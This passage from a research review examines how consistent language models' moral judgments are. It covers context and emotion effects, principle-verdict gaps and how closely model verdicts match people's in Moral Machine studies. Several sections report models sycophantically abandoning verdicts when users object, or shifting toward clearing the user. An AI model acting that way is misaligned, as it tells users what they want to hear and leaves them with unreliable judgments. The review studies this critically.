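| Under 10 billion | 11 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 10–100 billion | 2 | 12.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Over 100 billion | 2 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.7 |

They conclude that sensitivity of every kind increases with scale. The table supports this for emotion and relationships, but the models' response to consequences hardly changes. The evidence is also thin, because the two largest models, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, are versions of the same model, and the table leaves out the seven proprietary models, whose sizes are unknown. Even if the trend is real, it is not clearly a gain in coherence, because the larger models responded more to screams as well as to family ties.

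Newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly kept more firmly to the rules in the original scenarios. Sensitivity to context rose in newer open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, but fell in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.1 shifted by about 5 points in response to consequences, 4 to emotion and 5 to relationships, compared with averages of 10, 8 and 7 for the four OpenAI models. Across all 22 models, however, those that broke rules least often in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others.

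A larger shift does not necessarily mean more changed verdicts. A model that goes from breaking a rule 5% of the time to 20% still usually keeps it, while one that goes from 48% to 52% has reversed its usual choice. Newer Llama models started further from an even split, which may be why they reversed fewer choices even though they shifted more on average. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 were also decisive about the original scenarios but reversed often when consequences or emotion were added.

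Reasoning made little difference in the two models tested with it, except in how Qwen3 8B responded to consequences. That shift fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points, while the model's other two shifts fell by 1 point or less. GPT-5.1's average shifts changed by at most 1.5 points. Two models are too few to show a general effect.

### The narrator's emotions

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, varied the feelings of the person acting. They took 4,678 situations from Reddit on which people's moral views differ, such as buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation in two versions, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion, so that the narrator bought the puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

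The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. Each group has two reasonable and two unreasonable claims, and the researchers gave all four the same emotion. A group counts as reversed if the unreasonable claims end up rated higher than the reasonable ones.

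| Model | Change in rating, positive / negative emotion (Reddit) | Groups reversed, positive / negative emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 / −0.52 | 11 / 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 / −0.45 | 7 / 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 / −1.15 | 18 / 19 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 / +0.15 | 3 / 4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 / +0.12 | 14 / 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 / −0.17 | 3 / 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 / −0.24 | 4 / 3 |

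The last column shows that emotion reversed the order of ratings in up to 20% of groups, which Saim and Jiang summarise more loosely as reversing up to 20% of binary moral judgments. Emotion affected the smaller model more in both the Llama and the Qwen pair, which supports an effect of size. However, the Llama models come from slightly different versions, and Qwen3 30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so total size may not explain the difference.

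The reversals are better evidence of incoherence than the changes in rating, because an emotion can be relevant to judging a person's motives or character. One of the sentence patterns that GPT-5.1 could use, "out of anger", even gives a motive. Remorse is unpleasant, but it made actions more acceptable to the models, which is a reasonable response to someone who recognises a wrong. But adding the same emotion to both cases should not make it more reasonable to expect dinner after cheating than on a birthday. Models with similar changes in rating can also differ in how often their verdicts reverse. Positive emotion raised Qwen3 30B's ratings of these claims almost as much as Qwen3 8B's (0.79 points against 0.90), yet it reversed 3% of the larger model's groups and 18% of the smaller one's.

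Four people who rated 100 of the Reddit situations showed no consistent pattern. On average, they found the actions slightly more acceptable with either kind of emotion. These ratings only weakly support the researchers' claim that people lack the models' bias. The sample is tiny, and each person rated all three versions, which could have encouraged them to keep their ratings consistent.

### Users who object

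A bare objection tests a model's verdict more cleanly than an emotion does, because it adds no new facts about the case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. After a model had judged a scene, a simulated user disputed its verdict up to five times. On average, the models gave up 59% of their verdicts.

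| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Verdicts given up, in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7, 32 | 71, 77, 88 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2, 4, 8, 30 | 81, 60, 56, 70 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 78, 72, 90 |
| InternVL3 | 2, 8, 14, 38 | 50, 26, 25, 14 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4, 8, 14, 38 | 69, 35, 31, 17 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 7, 13 | 91, 71 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 7, 13, 34 | 96, 65, 17 |

The largest Qwen2.5 and Gemma models changed their verdicts under user pressure more often than the smaller models in their families, while larger InternVL and LLaVA models did so less often than smaller ones. Newer versions were not reliably steadier either, as InternVL3.5 changed its verdicts slightly more often than InternVL3 at each size they share. Liu and colleagues suggest that greater capability may amplify sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But the user also told the model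 which answer to give, so some models may have followed an instruction without being persuaded.

A model's steadiness also depends heavily on how it is tested. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures from the same collection without their captions and objected once to their verdicts. InternVL3.5 38B, among the steadiest models in the table above, reversed 66% of its verdicts. Models may reverse some verdicts simply because they are asked again. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) separates this effect from that of the objection by comparing an objection with a neutral follow-up message.

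Models can also change their verdicts when nobody objects. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares models' verdicts on personal conflicts with their replies to the user involved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the least of seven models, but it still shifted from blaming the user to clearing them at a rate of 27.7%, and never shifted the other way.

Liu and colleagues also counted it as a failure when a model changed its verdict after reading an invented cultural or historical background, which happened in 43% of cases on average. They say these backgrounds leave the morality of the scene unchanged, but they had asked another model to write backgrounds that would make the act right or wrong. When that model succeeded, changing the verdict was the correct response.

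### Telling coherence from insensitivity

A model that rarely changes its verdicts may have firm priorities, or it may be failing to respond to the case. The flat curves in Ajayi and colleagues' experiment are ambiguous in the same way. On one of Rabby and colleagues' two picture sets, Qwen3-VL 2B reversed 16% of its verdicts after an objection and the 32B version reversed 20%. But the 2B model had called 85% of the pictures morally wrong before the objection, and it called 99% wrong afterwards. LLaVA 1.6 7B changed fewer than 1% of its verdicts when a tick or a cross was added to the picture, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its poor vision, but it gave up 96% of them when a user objected.

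Sauter and Schirmer reduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts without teaching it anything about morality. They identified patterns in the model's internal activations that distinguished the varied scenarios from the originals, and subtracting these patterns brought its average shifts down to about zero or below. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) makes the same point about pressure. A model that ignored everything users told it would get an excellent score for resisting them but would not be trustworthy.

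Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's small response to emotion is robustness or insensitivity. Its low rate of reversed groups does not settle the question, because a model that rated every claim the same would have none. The gap between its ratings of reasonable and unreasonable claims would be more informative.

A better design would vary the same scenario in several ways, adding a reason to break the rule, a reason to keep it, an irrelevant passage of the same length, or an objection, with a neutral follow-up as the comparison for the objection. The invented figures below show how many points three models' verdicts might move.

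| Model | Reason to break the rule | Reason to keep it | Irrelevant passage | Objection, beyond neutral follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows reasons | +30 | −30 | 1 | 2 |
| Insensitive | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Follows anything | +30 | −30 | 25 | 40 |

A test that uses only irrelevant passages and objections cannot distinguish the first two models, and one that uses only reasons cannot distinguish the first from the third. To learn whether scale helps, researchers would need to run all the conditions on several sizes of one model family from the same release. They should also ask each model beforehand which features of a case ought to matter, because verdicts that ignore family ties are coherent if the model's answer was that family ties should not count.

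## Stated principles and verdicts on cases

Researchers measure principle-verdict consistency by asking a model to state a principle or rank values, then comparing its answer with its verdicts on relevant cases. The result depends heavily on how precise the principle is and whether the model is allowed to decline to state one.

### How to score a principle

Suppose a model judges eight cases in which someone breaks a promise. It calls five of them wrong and three acceptable. In two of the acceptable cases, breaking the promise prevented a serious injury. In the third, a man missed his friend's play because he was tired. Nobody was in danger in the five cases that the model called wrong.

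| Principle the model stated | Cases the principle decides | Verdicts that agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise. | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| You may break a promise to prevent serious injury, but for no other reason. | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Keeping promises is important, but context matters. | 0 | – | None |

Every row has the same verdicts but a different stated principle. The vague principle implies no verdict on any of the cases, so a researcher who only counted contradictions would find none and might call the model perfectly consistent.

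Many researchers ask for a ranking of values instead of a rule, and compare it with the ranking implied by the model's choices. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is the number of values,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

For example, a model might rank honesty first, then care, fairness and loyalty, but make choices that imply the same ranking with care and honesty swapped. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

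A low correlation is weaker evidence of incoherence than a broken rule. Someone who thinks honesty generally matters more than kindness may still tell a small lie to spare a friend great pain. If many of the cases set a small lie against great pain, that person will often choose kindness without contradicting their stated principle.

### Questionnaires and concrete cases

The 2024 study of moral hypocrisy by Nunes and colleagues used two instruments that psychologists had designed for people. One is a questionnaire that asks how relevant considerations such as unfair treatment are to deciding what is right or wrong. The other is a set of 68 short vignettes in which respondents rate how wrong particular acts are, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers give the example of Alex, who says unfairness is highly relevant but rates copying a classmate's exam answers and taking a shortcut in a marathon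 as "not at all wrong". They use "inconsistency" only for conflicts between two answers on the same instrument.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each instrument, but their questionnaire answers conflicted with their judgments of the vignettes. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not give valid results. The study shows that a model can look consistent on either instrument alone and still contradict itself across the two. The results can't isolate the effect of size, because the two models with valid results came from different companies.

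Alex's case is clear because his answers are extreme. It is much less clear how harshly someone who calls fairness "moderately" relevant should judge cheating. Psychologists can check whether people who value fairness more than others also judge cheating more harshly. That method is harder to apply to one model because its repeated answers may differ only by chance, in which case they would show no correlation even if the model's values and verdicts agreed.

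Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, made a similar comparison with ten newer models. They measured stated values with a standard questionnaire covering ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They then turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests. With only ten values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero or from the other.

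The ten models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the people's average, even though individual people differed widely. One likely reason is that some of the actions were better advice. If the action expressing security was usually the most sensible one, most respondents would choose it often, even if they cared more about independence. The low correlation with the questionnaire may therefore reflect how GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote the actions, as well as any gap between what models profess and what they choose. Because all ten models chose alike, their choices could show almost no difference by size.

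### General questions and specific choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. In most research on language models, the revealed preferences are also answers to hypothetical questions, but ones that describe a specific situation.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, four of them about moral dilemmas, and several specific situations for each. They put each general question to a model in ten paraphrases. If *P* is the share of answers that favour the principle the model usually endorses, the deviation is

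*D* = |*P*(specific situations) − *P*(general question)|.

A model that endorsed a principle in all ten paraphrases but followed it in only six of ten situations would have a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the moral dilemmas, it was 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini.

The researchers also used a second measure, KL divergence, which gives extra weight to departures from a view that the model had stated almost without exception. GPT-4.1 scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.42, which they interpret as a deeper change in GPT-4.1's internal principles. But they calculated both measures from the same answers, so neither can show what happens inside a model.

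An example from Gu and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify a contradiction. In GPT-4.1's answers, it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and a self-driving car should swerve and hit one person rather than five. But when swerving would hit two people, the answer was that the car should not swerve. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from a utilitarian principle, but the first two answers supported only sacrificing one life for five. Someone could consistently accept that exchange and reject two for five.

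The two verdicts can be reconciled under some principle, but not the one in the model's explanation, which was that swerving would harm people who were not otherwise at risk. That is equally true when the car would hit one person, so the principle would also forbid the swerve that the model recommended.

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, although it did choose when given a specific situation. The test therefore can't assess a model that avoids general commitments, much as the vague principle about promises couldn't be tested.

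### What a neutral answer changes

*Mind the Gap* shows how much the option of a neutral answer affects the result. The researchers compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in general, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, with the choices they made in 3,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma cast the model as an AI system, for example one that monitors a clinical trial. Another model had labelled the values that support each action, and the researchers used a rating system like the one for chess players to turn the choices into a ranking of the values.

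The researchers first forced a choice on both kinds of question, then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" on the general questions only, and finally allowed them on both. They excluded these neutral answers from the rankings. With neutral answers allowed only on the general questions, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, and it also rose for many other models. With neutral answers allowed on both, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

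A plausible explanation for the rise is that forced choices distort the ranking. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, and a model might have a firm priority in only 40 of them. If it must choose in all 120, the other 80 answers may reflect the order of the options or the wording of the question. Once the model can decline to choose, the ranking contains mostly firm priorities, which are more likely to guide its choices in the dilemmas.

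The fall instead occurred because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, leaving only a few choices from which to build the ranking. In that situation, a correlation near zero does not show that a model's choices contradict its values. A model that says "it depends" about privacy and security in general, and again about a particular case, has not contradicted itself. Its second answer may still be unhelpful, because the dilemma already supplies the details the choice was supposed to depend on.

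These results make it hard to give any model a single score for the gap between its stated and revealed preferences. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figure of 0.7 better measures whether the model's firm priorities guide its choices, because the figure of 0.2 partly measures what the model does when it has no firm priority. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found that the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them.

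The researchers also gave each model its own ranking as an instruction and told it always to follow the higher value. The models' choices did not reliably move closer to their rankings, and those of the Claude models moved further away. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it first appears, because ranking privacy "generally" above creativity does not imply that even a trivial loss of privacy outweighs a great creative gain. A model's judgments about which values an action supports may also differ from the labels.

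### Contradictions within one ethical theory

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions among a model's written answers without first asking it for a principle. They wrote four scenarios and combined each with three ethical theories, which were utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which judges them by the character they express). For each combination, they wrote three prompts that described the same events but stressed different considerations. Three models each answered all 36 prompts once, giving 108 answers.

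Google's Gemini models and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language that can express whether an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The researchers compared the three answers in each set. Their headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from the deontological prompts for a scenario in which a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child lies to comfort her. There, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted. For the other combinations of scenario and theory, the average rate ranged from 0% to 33%. Across the whole study, the paper's tables add up to 19 conflicts among 108 pairs, or 18%.

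Even some of these conflicts are doubtful. One prompt about the mother states that lying violates a universal duty and asks whether this is correct. Another states that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above protecting a vulnerable person, and asks the same question. The prompts ask about opposite acts, and each suggests an answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered the first by saying that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and the second by saying that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The researchers classify these answers as conflicting because the conditions they give differ, but the answers are too vague to contradict each other.

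The translation into logic can also create a conflict. In another scenario, a library manager must divide a limited budget. Llama called it "morally justifiable" to support the smaller branches, and later said that favouring the busy ones might also be justifiable. Both answers can be true if either policy is permissible. But the logical version of the first answer makes supporting the smaller branches an obligation, which rules out favouring the busy ones. The answers conflict only on this stronger reading, which is possible because Llama went on to call supporting the smaller branches the "morally correct decision".

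The study cannot show a trend by size.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Conflicting pairs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20 | 5 |

The smallest model had the fewest conflicts, but the models come from three developers and differ in age, design and training. GPT-OSS is also reasoning-trained. All three models are small by current standards. With only four scenarios, a single scenario can change the order of the models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how much its answers would vary if the prompt were repeated.

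### Reasons that do not match the action

Other researchers compare a model's verdict with the reason it gives. Because the principle and the verdict come from the same answer, there is less ambiguity about whether the principle applies. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* did this for 13 models and six classical dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers prompted the models to answer directly, to reason step by step first, or to answer as a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses.

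They classified each justification using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through upholding rules and social order at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. Most adults reason mainly at stage 4, but 86% of the models' responses fell in stages 5 and 6. Some models appealed to high principles but chose actions that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling". Overall, though, reasons and actions were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

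The paper's classification of actions is questionable because Kohlberg's stages describe why a person makes a choice, and people at the same stage can choose differently. The charts label breaking a rule as the principled action. In the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, nearly all responses followed the rule. If a model's response recommends telling the truth because patients have a right to it, the reasoning and the recommendation are consistent, but by the charts' standard they would look mismatched.

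Model judges assigned the stages, and no people checked their labels. The researchers compared three judges, whose average stages ranged from 5.35 to 5.47. Similar averages don't show that the judges agreed about individual responses, since two judges can have the same average and disagree on every one. The judges may also all tend to give fluent talk of rights and dignity a high stage. The overall totals also seem inconsistent with the breakdown by model. The totals put 14% of responses below stage 5, but the breakdown shows stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% each, which would account for less than 2% of all responses.

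The near-uniform stage labels across dilemmas are weak evidence that models ignore the details, though the researchers also read them as a failure to reason. A stage label records only the general type of reason given, and a judge who cites the constitution in every case can still decide each case on its facts. The models' actions did vary across dilemmas. Nearly all responses broke the rule in the dilemmas about a runaway trolley, stolen food and a broken promise, nearly all followed it in the doctor's case, and the other two dilemmas had mixed results.

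Other evidence somewhat supports the suspicion that high-stage language is superficial. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to models, cites studies in which scores for high-stage reasoning fell considerably when researchers changed the language or the prompt. A model that firmly grasps the principles should still apply them in another language, although weaker skills in some languages could also explain the fall.

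Model size had a statistically significant but small effect on the stage of a model's justifications. Dividing the models into small, medium and large explained 5% of the variation in stage (eta squared = 0.05). Mismatches between reasons and actions, which this figure does not measure, were largest in GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 80B, all mid-sized models. They were smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 235B, which are both large and reasoning-trained, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and reasoning training. GPT-OSS 120B, which had one of the largest mismatches, is also reasoning-trained.

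### Citing consequences and duties

A model that appeals to consequences in one case and duties in another may seem to be switching principles. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* that more capable models do this more often. They gave models 640 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must hit one of two people or groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the models' reasons into 16 types. Eight concern consequences, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society, and eight concern duties, such as treating people equally, protecting the vulnerable or obeying the law.

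The researchers checked this judge against human labels on a sample of answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. About 85% of the reasons it identified were correct, and it found about 86% of the reasons present in the answers. This makes its labels more trustworthy than the unchecked Kohlberg stages, at least for answers like those in the sample.

The score is the share of reasons about consequences minus the share about duties, so it runs from −1 (all duties) to +1 (all consequences). Every model cited consequences more when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. This difference was larger in models with higher scores on the MMLU exam, because more capable models cited consequences more often for unequal groups and duties more often for equal ones. The two changes largely cancelled out, so the overall score showed no significant trend with capability (*r* = −0.23).

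A single principle could produce this pattern: every life counts equally, so one should save as many people as possible and, when the numbers are equal, not favour anyone for their age or status. A model that follows this principle will mention numbers when they differ and equality when they don't. In the study, models that cited equality more often also tended to save more people, which fits the principle well. The growing difference between the two kinds of dilemma is therefore not evidence of growing inconsistency. More capable models may recognise more reliably which part of the principle applies.

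But it does not show that they follow the principle. A model might say that all lives are equal and then save the younger person in every one-against-one dilemma. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the model's stated reason with its choice when the groups are the same size. Samway and colleagues report a measure of choices only for groups of different sizes.

They also varied whether the model gave its reasons before or after deciding.

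| | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lives saved, as a share of those possible (%) | 79 | 64 |
| Balance of reasons (−1 all duties, +1 all consequences) | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Models that decided first saved fewer people but cited consequences more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because reasons about consequences include a person's expected contribution to society. A model could cite consequences to justify saving one doctor instead of five criminals.

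The kinds of reason a model cited were a better predictor of how often it saved the larger group when it gave its reasons before choosing than when it gave them afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model may give reasons afterwards only because an explanation is expected. The difference between the two orders is some evidence that writing out reasons first makes principles and verdicts more consistent. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared averages across models and did not test whether the reason in each answer supported the choice.

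They also compared six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts, which they had asked to reason before deciding. All six saved more people, and five cited consequences more often. The biggest difference was between Llama 3.1 8B, which saved 58% of the possible extra lives, and a version of it trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, which saved 87%. The reasoning models put more weight on the number of lives saved, which is a change in the principle they apply and doesn't show that they apply their own principles more consistently.

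### Evidence on size and reasoning

*Mind the Gap* provides the most direct evidence that capability matters. For 16 of the models, it compared scores on a general capability index with the agreement between stated and revealed rankings.

| Where neutral answers were allowed | Correlation between capability and agreement | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| General questions only | 0.58 | 0.02 |
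| General questions and dilemmas | −0.04 | 0.88 |

More capable models were more consistent under only one of the three methods, in which they could decline to rank values in general but had to choose in the dilemmas. This method is arguably the fairest, because it compares firm priorities with actual choices. But if capability made no difference and the three tests were independent, at least one would still reach a *p*-value of 0.02 about 6% of the time. A different measure of correlation gave 0.42 for the same data, with a *p*-value of 0.11. The trend could also arise because more capable models are better at recognising when they have no firm priority, which would make their stated rankings more accurate even if they applied their values no more consistently.

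*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) tested whether models can apply a principle that someone else gives them. The study gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas, such as whether a woman should keep her brother's affair secret. It then instructed each model to prioritize the value it had rejected, for example by telling it that truth matters more than loyalty, and counted how often the model changed its choice. Mistral 7B changed most often, in 85% of cases, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 83%. Llama 3 70B changed in 78% of cases and GPT-4o in 71%. The study found no consistent trend by model size.

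Mistral's high score may partly reflect a general tendency to change its answers. It reversed 21% of its choices when the researchers added bad consequences to the action it had chosen and good ones to the alternative, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o. When the models had to infer the preferred value from examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o scored highest, at 40% to 44%. Inferring a principle from cases may therefore depend more on capability than following one stated in the prompt does. Neither task tests whether a model follows its own principles.

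*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that coherence rises with capability across 20 models from ten providers. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose, so their choices determined what they did next. But they were choosing between tasks and questions, not giving moral verdicts, and such choices can be coherent without agreeing with the model's stated principles.

The evidence that larger or reasoning-trained models follow their own moral principles more closely is weak. It consists mainly of one correlation that depends on the method, and of small mismatches between principles and verdicts in two large reasoning-trained models. None of these researchers asked several sizes of one model family for their principles and then tested those principles on cases. In their study of wording, Lee and colleagues did compare two sizes in each of three families, and they found large differences.

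This measure is also harder to apply than the others. Software can detect whether a verdict changed when two options swapped places, or whether three choices form a cycle. But to tell whether a model violated its stated principle, someone has to decide what the principle implies for each case. Researchers make that decision in different ways, and the report *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that different tests have led to different conclusions about what models can do.

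Comparing models by size is also difficult because larger models' scores could rise without any change in their verdicts if they state more qualified principles. The score for promises rose this way, from 62.5% to 87.5%, when the principle gained an exception. The exception might reflect a better understanding of promises, or it might only make the principle harder to break. To tell which, researchers would need to ask for the exceptions before showing the model any cases, and report how many cases each principle decides.

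## Agreement with people and the quality of moral arguments

Researchers have compared many models on how closely their verdicts match people's and on how many of the points that experts consider important appear in the models' moral arguments. These measures are easy to mistake for coherence, but neither compares a model's own answers with each other, so a model could score well on both and still contradict itself.

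### Nine factors in the Moral Machine

The largest comparison with people uses the Moral Machine's runaway-car dilemmas. About 2.3 million people made 39.61 million choices in the original experiment, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). The dilemmas vary nine factors: the possible victims' age, sex, fitness, social status, species and number; whether they are passengers or pedestrians; whether pedestrians are crossing legally; and whether the car must swerve.

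Each factor's weight is the difference it makes to the chance of being spared. People's weight for age is 0.49, which means they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. In a straight choice between the two, that corresponds to sparing the young about 75% of the time. A weight of 0 means the factor made no difference on average, and a weight of 1 means it always decided the outcome.

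Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, calculated these weights for 75 configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some configurations are the same model with thinking mode on and off. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. If *w* is a model's weight for a factor and *h* is the average human weight, the model's distance from people is

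*D* = √( (*w*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*w*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*w*₉ − *h*₉)² ).

A model with exactly the average human weights would have a distance of 0.

### What ten times the parameters buys

Larger models were closer to people. If *S* is the number of parameters, the best-fitting curve was

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

The distance scales with the number of parameters to the power −0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters has a distance about 21% smaller. Halving the distance takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many parameters. The exponent has a standard error of 0.01, and a change of that size in either direction would make the required increase roughly 550-fold or 2,200-fold. The largest model in the study has about 3,700 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the curve falls by only 56% over the whole range.

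Size accounted for half of the variation between models (*R*² = 0.50, measured on logarithmic scales), so two models of the same size can still differ considerably. A logarithmic curve fitted almost as well (*R*² = 0.47), so the data give little reason to prefer this formula or to rely on it for models larger than those tested. The sizes of the commercial models are also estimates.

Models that reasoned before answering were closer to people, but this advantage shrank as models got larger. Takemoto's coefficients imply that reasoning reduces the distance from people by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, with no estimated benefit left at 1,000 billion. The analysis groups reasoning-trained models with models in thinking mode, so it cannot separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of writing out a reasoning trace.

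Release date made no detectable difference once size was taken into account (*p* = 0.76). This is weak evidence that newer versions are no closer to people, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. In the full analysis, the estimate for each additional year is compatible with a change in distance from people between a 3% fall and a 20% rise. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) had earlier compared 52 models and also found that updates did not reliably bring models closer to people, and sometimes moved them further away.

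### Matching the average without being consistent

Takemoto describes the trend as an improvement in moral judgment, but a model's preferences can be close to people's without being coherent. The invented example below uses two factors, with human weights of 0.6 for sparing people over pets and 0.5 for sparing the young over the old. Half of the dilemmas concern species and half concern age.

| Model | Weight for species | Weight for age | Distance from people | Answers that change when the question is repeated (%) |
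|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always spares people, and always spares the young | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Picks at random, at the same rates as people | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 35 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 50 |

The second model matches people perfectly but contradicts itself on about a third of repeated questions. The first never contradicts itself but is nearly as far from people as the coin-tosser is. Human weights are moderate partly because people disagree with each other. A million people could each follow a fixed rule and still produce an average weight of 0.5. A single model with that weight is either making some finer distinction between the cases or being inconsistent, and the weight alone isn't enough to tell which.

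Real models can resemble the first row. *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that in Ahmad and Takemoto's comparison, GPT-4 had weights above 0.9 where people's were about 0.6. In a straight choice, GPT-4 would pick the favoured side at least 95% of the time, while people would pick it about 80% of the time. GPT-4's firm preferences counted against it on this measure, although firm preferences are easier to follow consistently than weak ones.

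The distance has some relation to coherence. A model that always answers "Case 1" has weights near zero on a balanced set of dilemmas, because its answers do not depend on the victims. As this bias weakens, the weights can move away from zero, and the distance falls if they move in the direction people favour. Some of the fall in distance could therefore come from reduced framing susceptibility, like the reduction Oh and Demberg found in a larger Llama model for choices between people and pets. Takemoto used one prompt for every model and did not report how often answers changed when a dilemma was repeated or relabelled, so it is unknown how much of the fall this explains.

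Takemoto also observed that large models vary less in their distance from people, and suggested two explanations. The models may be converging on one moral profile, or scale may make each model more consistent internally. The smaller spread is no evidence for the second explanation. Ten models that chose by coin toss would all have weights of about zero and almost the same distance from people, yet each would contradict itself half the time. Ten models that each followed a different strict rule could vary widely in that distance and still be perfectly consistent. Large models may also resemble each other because their developers use similar data and fine-tuning methods.

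### Larger models further from people

On a different test, more capable models agree less with people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used short vignettes based on Moral Foundations Theory, such as one in which an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Models from six developers rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

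On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models differed more from people, mainly because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly.

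The evidence for this trend is much weaker than Takemoto's. Kirgis reduced each model's ratings of about 100 vignettes to two coordinates, which leave out some of the differences between models. Kirgis then plotted the coordinates and judged the distances by eye, without fitting a trend to size. The plot also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of release date, since many of the models closest to people were older as well as smaller. Kirgis calls the results preliminary.

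Even so, both results can be true. Takemoto included models so small that many of their answers may be close to random, and almost any sensible preference would bring them closer to people. Kirgis tested no such models. The topics also differed. Most people would save a person rather than a pet, but they disagree more about how bad it is to mock an employer, and a developer's fine-tuning choices can have more influence on that kind of question. The human samples differed too, with volunteers from around the world in one study and a cross-section of Americans in the other.

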